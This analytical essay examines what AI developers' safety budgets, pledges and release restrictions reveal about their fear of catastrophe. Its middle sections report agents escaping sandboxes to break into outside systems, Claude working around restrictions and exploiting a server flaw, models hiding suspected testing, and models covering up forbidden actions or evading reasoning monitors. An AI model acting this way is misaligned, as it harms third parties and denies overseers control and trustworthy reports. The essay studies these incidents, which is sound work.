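A shortage of ideas for safety research can't explain why a developer moves quickly, because a company that has run out of useful safety experiments can still train its next model more slowly while its researchers think. If it doesn't slow down, it needs another reason, and most developers cite the race with their competitors.

### Building the technology as a safety strategy

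Anthropic also argues that its spending on powerful models is part of its effort to prevent disaster. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, it calls its work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a leading company's safety methods and responsible practices.

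A leader who cares about everyone could still keep building if they believed that stopping would raise the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20 percent if Anthropic closed, and 15 percent if it stayed near the front and its rivals copied its methods. Closing would then add 5 percentage points of risk. The more its leaders feared catastrophe, and the more people they cared about, the more they would want to keep building.

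A developer following this strategy should publish its safety methods for rivals to copy, and should judge its success partly by whether they do. It has reason to stay near the frontier but less reason to advance it. Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy, because it works best for the leading company, and leading also speeds up everyone else. A plan to fully automate AI research before competitors do is hard to reconcile with merely keeping up.

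Every developer can use the defense that the world is safer with its own company in front. If the leaders of five companies each believe this, all five will race, though at most one can be right about being the most careful. Each may be sincere, but the belief is also convenient for someone who wants to win.

It would also justify almost any division of the budget, since money for a stronger model counts as money for safety. Amodei does say that if Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". Outsiders could check that promise only if the company had specified in advance what evidence would make it stop.

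## What different kinds of safety work indicate

Suppose one developer spends a billion dollars on making its assistant follow instructions, and another spends the same sum on safeguards against its own models. Only the second developer's spending would be hard to explain if nobody at the company were worried.

The composition of a budget also avoids one of the problems with its total. Take a developer with a fixed safety budget that it divides between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. In the model from the earlier calculations, it does best when the last dollar spent on each removes the same expected loss. If both catastrophes would cost it the same, its private loss appears on both sides of that equation and cancels, which leaves

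*p*₁/*p*₂ = (*k*₁/*k*₂) × exp(*s*₁/*k*₁ − *s*₂/*k*₂)

where 1 stands for misalignment and 2 for misuse. Say that dividing either risk by *e* costs 1 billion dollars, and that the developer spends 700 million on misalignment and 300 million on misuse. It then thinks misalignment about 1.5 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, whether it counts only its shareholders' losses or everyone's. If misalignment work were twice as expensive, the same split would imply a ratio of 2.1.

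How a developer splits its safety budget between two risks can't show how large it thinks either risk is. Credences of 20 and 13 percent would produce nearly the same split as 2 and 1.3 percent. To judge whether the developer fears catastrophe at all, an observer has to consider how likely it would be to fund each item without that fear.

### Likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another. To update her beliefs, an observer multiplies the odds she gave before by this ratio. Here is an illustration with invented figures, in which she starts with even odds that a developer's leaders seriously fear catastrophe:

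| Item in the budget | Share of fearful developers that would fund it | Share of unafraid developers that would fund it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | 96% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Control research | 60% | 20% | 3 |

Seeing the alignment training raises her odds from even to 1.2 to 1, or 55 percent. Seeing the control research as well raises them to 3.6 to 1 (1.2 × 3), or 78 percent. The amounts spent don't directly affect this calculation, so alignment training would have changed her mind very little even if it took nine-tenths of the budget.

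The absence of a kind of safety work is also evidence. If the odds that a developer is fearful start out even, learning that it does no control research would lower them to 0.4/0.8, or 1 to 2. Learning that it does no alignment training would lower them to 1 to 5, because nearly every fearful developer would do some.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the items are independent both among developers who fear the risk and among those who don't. Within each group, companies that fund one item must be no more likely than the rest to fund the other. Safety projects rarely meet this condition, because a single manager, regulator or public scandal often leads to several at once.

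The error can be large. Suppose that an interpretability team also has a ratio of 3, with the same 60 and 20 percent. If it were independent of control research, seeing both would give odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent. But suppose that unafraid developers fund either one only when a big investor demands a complete safety program, so that 20 percent of them fund both and the rest fund neither. Fearful developers still decide on each separately, so 36 percent of them fund both. The ratio for the pair is then 36/20, or 1.8, and the observer ends at 64 percent. If she had seen the control research first, she would have been at 75 percent, and learning of the interpretability team would have made her less confident, because a developer that funds both may be meeting an investor's demand.

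A project's value as evidence therefore depends on whom it was meant to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes a developer that shares its critics' fears but has to hurry from one that acts under pressure. The hurried developer chooses the measures that remove the most risk for their cost, while the pressured one chooses those that best satisfy its employees, regulators or the public, which may be different measures. An effective but dull project that no outsider asked for is therefore better evidence of fear than a famous one, but outsiders are least likely to hear about such projects.

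### Alignment

Alignment training is the clearest example of a joint product, so spending on it indicates very little about a developer's beliefs about catastrophic risk. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the team that develops ways to train the company's model, Claude, to be helpful, harmless and honest also designs the assistant's "persona".

Other safety research addresses problems that today's models don't have. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) is Evan Hubinger's public adaptation of a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic. He thinks current models are "pretty well aligned", and would find it a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical person. But he is very worried about future models. If Anthropic shares his view of current models, it has much less commercial reason to pay for his research than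 for alignment training, because its customers aren't complaining about the problem he studies.

A company that isn't worried about AI risk might still pay for safety research to win scientific prestige, to get an early start on products it expects to sell in five years, or to keep good researchers who care about the subject. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified, and that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, starting long before anyone got rich from language models. This is good evidence of what the researchers believe, but a company can employ sincere people for commercial reasons.

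### Interpretability

Businesses that aren't concerned with extinction risk also want to know why a model did what it did. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), analysts at Barclays say they use interpretability to monitor AI. OpenAI has held talks about buying or working with Goodfire, a start-up that studies how models work internally, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

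The same tool can serve both product work and safety work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic built. One copy of a model turns a piece of its internal activity into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction close to the original. The descriptions can reveal what a model has guessed about a user, such as gender or occupation, which a product team might want to know to remove bias. Anthropic also used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

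That use is harder to explain commercially. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts an earlier audit that shows why. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a hundred scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving, and it misbehaved in none of them. In more than 80, it remarked that it might be in a test. Researchers then altered its internal activity to suppress this suspicion, and under some settings it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 percent of scenarios. A company that wanted only a good result to show its customers could have stopped after the first result. Still, the admission wasn't very damaging. Even the altered model misbehaved no more often than its predecessor, which did so in about 11 percent of scenarios, and Anthropic thought that noticing a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles.

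Interpretability researchers often say they are motivated by fear of catastrophe. The team at Google DeepMind writes that it does this work because it is "highly concerned about existential risks". For example, it wants to tell whether a model that sabotages code was scheming or merely confused, since the two call for very different responses. As with Hubinger, this is better evidence of the team's beliefs than of Google's.

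On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had changed substantially over the past year. The team had mainly pursued a long-term program to understand neural networks completely. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now focuses more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some readers will take this as a forecast that disaster is at most 18 months away.

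The 18 months are a limit on how long the research may take to become useful, and Lindsey doesn't say when a catastrophe might happen. A team that expected superhuman AI in 2028 might well choose such a limit, but so might a team that was tired of waiting for results. The team also continues to do basic science on how models think and generalize, which would be a strange use of its time if it expected to have only 18 months left.

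Much of the change is about which research has proved tractable. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, whereas translating its internal activity into text is going well. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team doesn't think them reliable enough to be a main line of defense. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) described giving up "ambitious reverse-engineering" for practical problems on which the team could measure progress. Researchers could have made either change even if their fears had stayed the same or eased.

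Outsiders disagree about how feasible the original program was. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even of networks whose numbers are random, where there is nothing to explain. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to photographs of people. But Goodfire argues that models are easier to read than most researchers assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports Goodfire's finding that removing 92 percent of the weakest neuron activations raises a model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Two developers with the same fears could therefore make opposite decisions about a long-term program, depending on whom they believed.

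Lindsey also points out that AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and he says someone has to find out why. He adds that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch such behavior. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The team evidently thinks that misbehavior is already a problem and could become harder to detect. But a company whose agents attack strangers' computers needs to investigate even if it expects nothing worse, so the statement is much better evidence of concern about present misconduct than of a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

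### Sandboxing and the incidents of 2026

Software companies routinely test risky programs in isolation, so using a sandbox shows almost nothing about how dangerous a developer believes its AI to be. Several sandboxes failed in 2026, and observers could ask whether developers had put enough effort into them.

In July, AI agents working on a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitoring system "would have caught the initial relevant activity" more than a day before the breach, had it been running. It is unclear from this wording whether OpenAI already had the system in July. If it did, it had paid for a safeguard and failed to switch it on where it was needed. If it deployed the system afterwards, the spending was a response to the incident. Someone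 who saw only a line for monitoring in OpenAI's accounts couldn't tell which had happened.

Two outside groups, Redwood Research and the AI evaluator METR, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of interpretability, and the main model involved was no longer available even to OpenAI's researchers. The investigators may have had no suitable tool, since Google DeepMind's team had already written that most existing techniques struggle with agents doing long tasks in complex environments. The lack of interpretability work in the report therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI had never taken it seriously.

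Anthropic had failures of its own, including the three break-ins it disclosed in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth. In each case an outside partner had built the test, and Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but the company came across it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

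Carelessness explains this lapse better than competition or the price of safety does, because checking that a test environment is offline costs little and hardly slows a company down. People who are afraid of AI's risks can still be careless. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed, and the company found no further incidents as bad as the four. A firm worried only about headlines might not have searched so widely for unknown incidents. But METR was about to see some of the transcripts, and it is less embarrassing for a company to find an incident itself than to have an outsider find it.

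A month later the company disclosed milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a token or fee, and bypassed limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies, and the company briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact minimal. Even so, it switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were in order, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary.

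The suspension came after the incidents, so it wasn't foresight about them. The timing doesn't show whether the company acted because it had learned something, because it was embarrassed, or both, since either would have made it act then. Embarrassment is enough to explain the suspension, given that the government was involved. So is the prospect of being sued, or the wish to sell reliable agents. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but points out that users give its models ambiguous tasks every day.

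The scope of the suspension is slight evidence of learning, because it covered every internal evaluation, not only those that had gone wrong, and presumably made it harder to test how Claude behaves on the live web. Amodei also appears to have learned from an incident that embarrassed a rival. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) notes that his September essay gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of two developments that had changed his view of pacing, along with AI's growing role in building AI.

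Still, almost any company would have tightened its sandboxes after such a summer, so the likelihood ratio of doing so is close to 1. Thorough isolation before July would have had a higher ratio. A better test of Anthropic's motives will be which safeguards it has built by the time it restores internet access, and whether it maintains them after press coverage fades.

### Control

Control is meant to make even a misaligned model safe to use. A developer that was sure its alignment training had worked could still have reason to fund other kinds of safety work, but it would have no need for control. Spending on control therefore suggests that a developer takes seriously the possibility that its own models don't share its aims.

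A developer that spends money on monitoring its AI agents doesn't necessarily expect them to take over the world. Most of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October were what it calls persistence, in which a model that can't finish a task as instructed works around the restriction instead of stopping. This mild misalignment is a nuisance to any business that uses agents. *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), from the safety research group Apollo Research, advertises a job for a product engineer in monitoring. The group also offers a monitoring product called Watcher, presumably because it expects companies to want one.

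A likelihood ratio depends on which two hypotheses the observer compares. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70 percent of developers that fear a takeover would fund control, compared with 60 percent of those that expect only mild misbehavior and 10 percent of those that expect none. Funding control is then strong evidence that a developer fears a takeover rather than expects no misbehavior (a ratio of 7), but it barely distinguishes fear of a takeover from an expectation of mild misbehavior (a ratio below 1.2). To tell those two apart, an observer would need to know what the developer designed its safeguards to withstand. Safeguards against a model that deliberately tries to defeat them are preparation for something worse than persistence.

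Control work is also less informative about sincerity because a company under pressure might choose it for being easy to demonstrate. Redwood Research, which has long promoted control, likes it partly because outsiders can check it more reliably than alignment, even at a company that isn't sincerely trying. One of the public measurements that Anthropic proposed in September was how well it can oversee its agents and intervene in what they do. A company might measure this because it is frightened and wants to know the result, or because it wants to publish the result to reassure the public.

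Some control measures also cost very little. Google DeepMind's team values one type of monitor because it reuses computation the model has already done. Such a precaution implies only that the developer assigns the risk at least a tiny probability. A more expensive measure, such as keeping a model away from profitable work because nobody can yet supervise it there, would imply a much higher minimum probability.

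### Safeguards against biological misuse

A developer that blocks requests for help with biological weapons is guarding against misuse by its users. It could be fully committed to this work while believing that its models will always obey. Obedience makes the safeguards more necessary, because an obedient model without them would help a terrorist as readily as a student.

Anthropic has done much more than build a simple filter. It pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many weaknesses in its chemical and biological filters as the hundreds of participants in that program did together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' findings on its biological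 weapons filters. Anthropic said it set the goal because it may one day face attackers more sophisticated than any it can now simulate, including large teams working for governments.

This work is better evidence of foresight than sandboxing is, because Anthropic set the goal in advance and aimed to stop stronger opponents than it was used to. The filters may also cost it some business if they turn away legitimate biologists. But a company could do all this to avoid lawsuits or the ruinous publicity of having helped start an epidemic. It would need to believe that such an epidemic was possible, but not that it would threaten humanity.

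Amodei's 25 percent estimate could include both an engineered plague and a rebellion by machines. Spending on biological safeguards supports the part of the estimate that comes from malicious people, but it is almost no evidence that he fears the models themselves.

The ratings below are judgments. "Weak" means a likelihood ratio below 2, "moderate" means between 2 and 5, and "strong" means above 5. Each rating applies only to the belief named in its row.

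| Kind of work | Belief it bears on | Main ordinary motive | Strength and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Misaligned models could cause a catastrophe | A better assistant to sell | Weak: every developer needs it for its product |
| Alignment research on future models | Misaligned models could cause a catastrophe | Prestige, and keeping researchers | Moderate: it solves no problem that current customers have |
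| Interpretability | Models may have dangerous aims that tests miss | Debugging and scientific interest | Weak in general, moderate for audits that could discredit a good test result |
| Sandboxing after an incident | Agents could do serious damage outside the company | Avoiding lawsuits and embarrassment | Weak: an unafraid company would do the same |
| Control | A model may be misaligned even after training | Reliable agents | Strong for misalignment of some kind, weak for a takeover as opposed to mild misbehavior |
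| Safeguards against biological misuse | Users could cause mass deaths with a model's help | Avoiding liability and scandal | Moderate: Anthropic prepared for attackers stronger than those it had faced, but fear of scandal could explain much of it |

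## When costly actions are credible signals

Developers know that outsiders study their safety work to infer what company leaders believe, and they do some of that work with those outsiders in mind. A *signal* is an action someone takes partly so that others will see it and draw a conclusion. Many actions reveal a belief without being signals. A man who gets up at night to check his locks reveals that he fears burglars, although he thinks nobody is watching. An alarm company's sign on his lawn is a signal because he put it there for burglars to see, but he could have bought the sign without the alarm.

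Outsiders seldom hear about a developer's private actions, so they mostly have to judge actions that the developer expected them to see. One problem with such actions, according to *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), is "fakeability", or how easily someone can send the signal without doing what it stands for. A high cost solves this problem only under a particular condition.

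### Why the cost has to differ

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly action can inform people even if it achieves nothing else. In his example, employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see whether she has a degree. If less able people find studying harder, a degree can be demanding enough that only able people think a graduate's higher salary is worth the work. Graduates then turn out to be worth that salary to employers, even if their courses taught them nothing useful.

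The same reasoning applies to safety spending. Suppose two developers would each gain $2 billion from a reputation for taking catastrophe seriously, because customers and recruits would trust them more. Each dollar spent on safety earns either developer 10 cents by improving its product. One developer is worried about catastrophe and values the reduction in risk at another 40 cents, so its net cost is 50 cents per dollar. The other isn't worried, so its net cost is 90 cents.

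Observers trust any developer that spends at least *s*. The worried developer gains by spending *s* if 0.5 × *s* is less than 2 billion dollars, which is true when *s* is below 4 billion. The unworried developer gains only if 0.9 × *s* is less than 2 billion, which is true when *s* is below about 2.2 billion.

| Spending that observers require | Worried developer's net gain from meeting it | Unworried developer's net gain from meeting it | Who spends |
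|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $1.25 billion | $0.65 billion | Both |
| $3 billion | $0.5 billion | −$0.7 billion | Only the worried developer |
| $5 billion | −$0.5 billion | −$2.5 billion | Neither |

If the requirement is between about 2.2 and 4 billion dollars, the two developers act differently and observers can tell them apart (a *separating* outcome). Otherwise, they act alike and observers learn nothing (a *pooling* outcome).

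The 3 billion dollars is informative because a dollar of safety costs the worried developer 50 cents and the unworried one 90 cents. If it cost both 90 cents, the unworried developer would meet any requirement the worried one would, so no amount of spending would distinguish them. A company that destroyed 3 billion dollars in cash would prove that it had the money and badly wanted to impress someone, but not that it was afraid of AI.

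The gap also has to come from belief. Suppose both developers are equally worried, but one has over a hundred billion dollars in the bank and the other is struggling to pay for chips. The rich one will part with a dollar more easily, so high spending would distinguish rich developers from poor ones, and observers would be wrong to take it as a sign of greater worry.

A signal can also stop working when a good reputation becomes more valuable. If a developer is about to sell shares and trust becomes worth 5 billion dollars to it, the separating range rises to 5.6 to 10 billion dollars. Spending 3 billion used to identify the worried developer, but now the unworried one would spend it too.

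The value of a reputation lowers the credence that a budget implies, just as profit from a better product does. If nobody were watching, the worried developer in the example would spend nothing, because each dollar would cost more than it brought back. An observer who ignored reputation would assume that the developer's last dollar reduced its expected loss by 90 cents instead of 40, and would calculate a credence more than twice the true one.

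### Four kinds of cost

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, applied signalling theory to AI in a 2023 report called *Decoding Intentions*. It drew on four mechanisms from earlier research on signalling:

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in facilities for testing AI |
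| Installment costs | In the future | Continuing to account for how data centers use their chips |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can offset them later | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender loses something if it backs down. The definition leaves out Spence's condition that an insincere sender must lose more than a sincere one. The four mechanisms meet that condition to different degrees.

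A public commitment can easily be a credible signal if breaking it carries a large penalty and people can notice the breach, because only a developer that plans to break it expects to be penalized. A testing facility costs the same to build whatever the builder believes, so it separates developers only if the worried ones get more use out of it. Interpretability research is closest to the example of 50 and 90 cents, since a developer that fears hidden aims in its models gets something back that an unworried one doesn't. An installment cost keeps observers up to date, because they can see when a developer stops paying.

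*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same four mechanisms to the question of how the United States could convince rival countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. It identifies two difficulties that also affect companies. One is that AI might make its owner so powerful that today's penalties become trivial. A penalty makes a promise convincing only if it exceeds what even an aggressive sender could gain by breaking the promise. Otherwise, such a sender can pretend to be restrained until it has the technology. A few weeks of bad press would do little to deter a developer that expected to automate much of the economy.

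The other difficulty is that a sender's aims can change after it sends the signal. Spence's graduates don't become less able after they are hired, but a government or company can replace the people who made a promise, and those who stay can change their minds as they gain power. Patell and Guest point out that a signal may then fail even if it would be credible from a sender with fixed aims.

CSET's report also included a case study of how companies released language models. Helen Toner, one of the report's authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time. The report praised Anthropic for holding back its first Claude model until another company had released something similarly capable, and described the delay as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that followed ChatGPT. It classed the ground Anthropic lost by waiting as an installment cost that the company couldn't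 offset later.

How much the delay reveals about Anthropic's beliefs depends on how much the company expected to lose by it. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 surprised nearly everyone, including OpenAI, so a company that held back a chatbot earlier that year may have expected to lose very little, even if the delay looks expensive in hindsight. But few outsiders knew about the delay at the time, which makes it less likely that Anthropic did it for show. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

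### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI's best-known safety commitment was a case of tying hands. On 5 July 2023 the company announced a "Superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It hoped to solve the problem within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and said it was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date to the effort. Leike wrote that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

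The promise was much less definite than it sounded. It covered a share of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", which was a fixed quantity, while the company's total compute was growing fast. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and its total tripled every year. The 20,000 chips it had promised would be 6.7 percent of the total after one year and 0.25 percent after four.

The announcement also spread the compute "over the next four years" without giving a schedule. One person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. In the example, the team could have expected anything from 1,000 to 20,000 chips in its first year.

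It was also unclear who would receive the compute. In one passage of the announcement, OpenAI promised it to "this effort", just after introducing the new team. In another, OpenAI promised it to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment, and added that it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could therefore have counted other teams' work towards the 20 percent.

Less than a year later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Half a dozen sources said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. The company set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed refusals of these extra requests to the team, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the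 decisions. The team did publish research, including experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

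In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. That figure matches the slowest schedule the team had considered possible, so OpenAI could have argued in the first year that it was still keeping its promise. That argument became much harder to make after OpenAI closed the team, which had been its main hope of solving the problem.

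OpenAI did not answer Fortune's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. Kahn took the rest of their statement to mean that the company would focus more on testing models in development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Altman later told the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't match much of traditional AI safety, though OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

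The pledge alone was weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders feared superintelligence. Its vague terms made a breach hard to prove, so a company that wasn't worried might have made the same pledge to recruit alignment researchers. Sutskever's decision to make alignment his main research was more informative. It left the chief scientist less time for other work, which he would have found hard to accept if he thought the problem was imaginary. But it is evidence about Sutskever's beliefs, not those of the people who later refused his team's requests.

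Those refusals are better evidence of what the leaders wanted, because the leaders refused in private, with no audience to impress. A team with 1 or 2 percent of the compute should also have had more valuable experiments left to run than a team with 20 percent. By refusing it more chips, the leaders showed that they valued even those experiments less than the chips' other uses.

A broken promise can leave observers more doubtful than they were before the developer made it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 percent of fearful developers would pledge compute to a safety team, compared with 40 percent of unafraid ones. Of those that made the pledge, 30 percent of the fearful and 80 percent of the unafraid would then give the team far less than they promised. An observer who started with even odds that a developer's leaders were afraid would be 60 percent confident of it after the pledge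 and 36 percent confident after the breach.

Despite the breach, Altman and Brockman may have thought that superintelligence was dangerous but that this research wouldn't help, which would fit their preference for testing. Internal politics also mattered. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to fire Altman, who soon returned, and Sutskever never went back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's compute problems got worse after that, and his sources said nobody left on the team had enough influence to win its case.

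If the team's compute shortage began in November, OpenAI may have meant what it said in July and changed afterward. Patell and Guest warn that senders can change in this way. But one of Kahn's sources said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, which would suggest that the leaders were insincere when they made the promise or hadn't worked out what it would require.

In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its own promise to pause, so outsiders didn't have to learn about it from employee leaks. But the change also showed that the company could withstand the penalty for backing down. Observers should give both companies' next promises less weight unless breaking them would carry a larger penalty.

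### Delayed and restricted releases

A delay has an advantage over a promise as evidence, because the company has already lost the time. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue. It had already delayed training a new base model by more than a month to better protect its model weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

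Such a delay can be expensive. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would have raised sales by 10%, releasing it a month late would cost about $560 million in revenue and give rivals another month to catch up.

An unworried developer would mind that loss just as much and would see less reason to accept it. But it would also want to protect its trade secrets, so its net cost might not be much higher than a worried developer's. The delay is therefore at best moderate evidence, mainly that Anthropic fears theft. We can infer little from it about whether Anthropic expects its models to turn against people.

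Anthropic's most famous restriction came on 7 April 2026, when it published a 244-page description of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. It had concluded that the model was too good at cyberattacks for a broad release to be responsible. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defenses before attackers had similar tools. In June, it extended the program to about 150 more organizations, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, 2026).

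Restricting Mythos probably lost Anthropic fewer sales than one might think, because the company was short of compute and could use the chips to serve other models to paying customers. The restriction also left Anthropic with a research tool that its rivals lacked. According to *concerning macrostrategic implications of fable 5 export*, employees informally estimated that Mythos made Anthropic's research about four times as fast, while another estimate was 1.55 times. The same post accuses Anthropic of making a later model, Fable 5, worse at machine learning so that competitors couldn't use it to speed up their work, and says the company later switched to less controversial methods.

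A developer with no fear of cyberattacks could therefore have restricted Mythos to protect its lead. If the lead was valuable enough, the restriction would even have cost that developer less than a developer that worried about cyberattacks but cared little about racing. Spence's condition requires the opposite, that the restriction cost the worried developer less.

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public while its own researchers used it. This is what one would expect from a company that feared what outsiders might do with the model, and either trusted the model's aims or thought its internal safeguards were good enough. A developer that distrusted the model's aims would be especially careful about letting it do research inside the company, where it could affect the design of its successors.

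Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorized group reached Mythos on the day it was announced, using a contractor's access to an outside supplier's systems. This can happen to any company, so one breach is poor evidence that Anthropic didn't take the danger seriously. But the amount Anthropic spent on securing such suppliers would be better evidence of how much it feared misuse than the announcement.

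Other developers soon restricted their own models. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) notes TIME's April 2026 coverage of leading companies limiting access to their most capable systems, including Mythos and GPT-Rosalind. Once every leading developer restricts access, observers can no longer tell from the restrictions which ones are worried, and they would learn more from a company that broke with the practice.

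Observers also have to check that the developer chose the restriction. On 12 June 2026 the federal government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that, from outside, this was hard to distinguish from a voluntary pause. The suspension might have cost more than any of Anthropic's voluntary delays, but it was evidence of what officials wanted.

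A safeguard can also become less disruptive to users without the developer becoming less worried. In September 2026, Anthropic said its new models would interrupt users' medical and biological questions 85 percent less often, and some users' cybersecurity work about 60 percent less often. OpenAI meanwhile warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might stop legitimate tasks by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted the two companies shortly before Anthropic's prospectus became public.

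On those figures alone, OpenAI was accepting a larger commercial cost for safety. But Anthropic might have built filters that were better at telling a biologist from a terrorist, and so could interrupt fewer people while stopping just as many attacks. Those filters would be a reducible cost in CSET's sense, because the company had paid for them earlier and was now earning the money back. We would need to know how many dangerous requests got through before and after the change to tell whether Anthropic had relaxed its standards.

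### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's most expensive dispute in 2026 was with the US government. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to require that AI companies allow "any lawful use". He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

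President Trump said that month that he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Claude a "supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued. It said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business (New York Post, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

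The courts have disagreed about the designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will.

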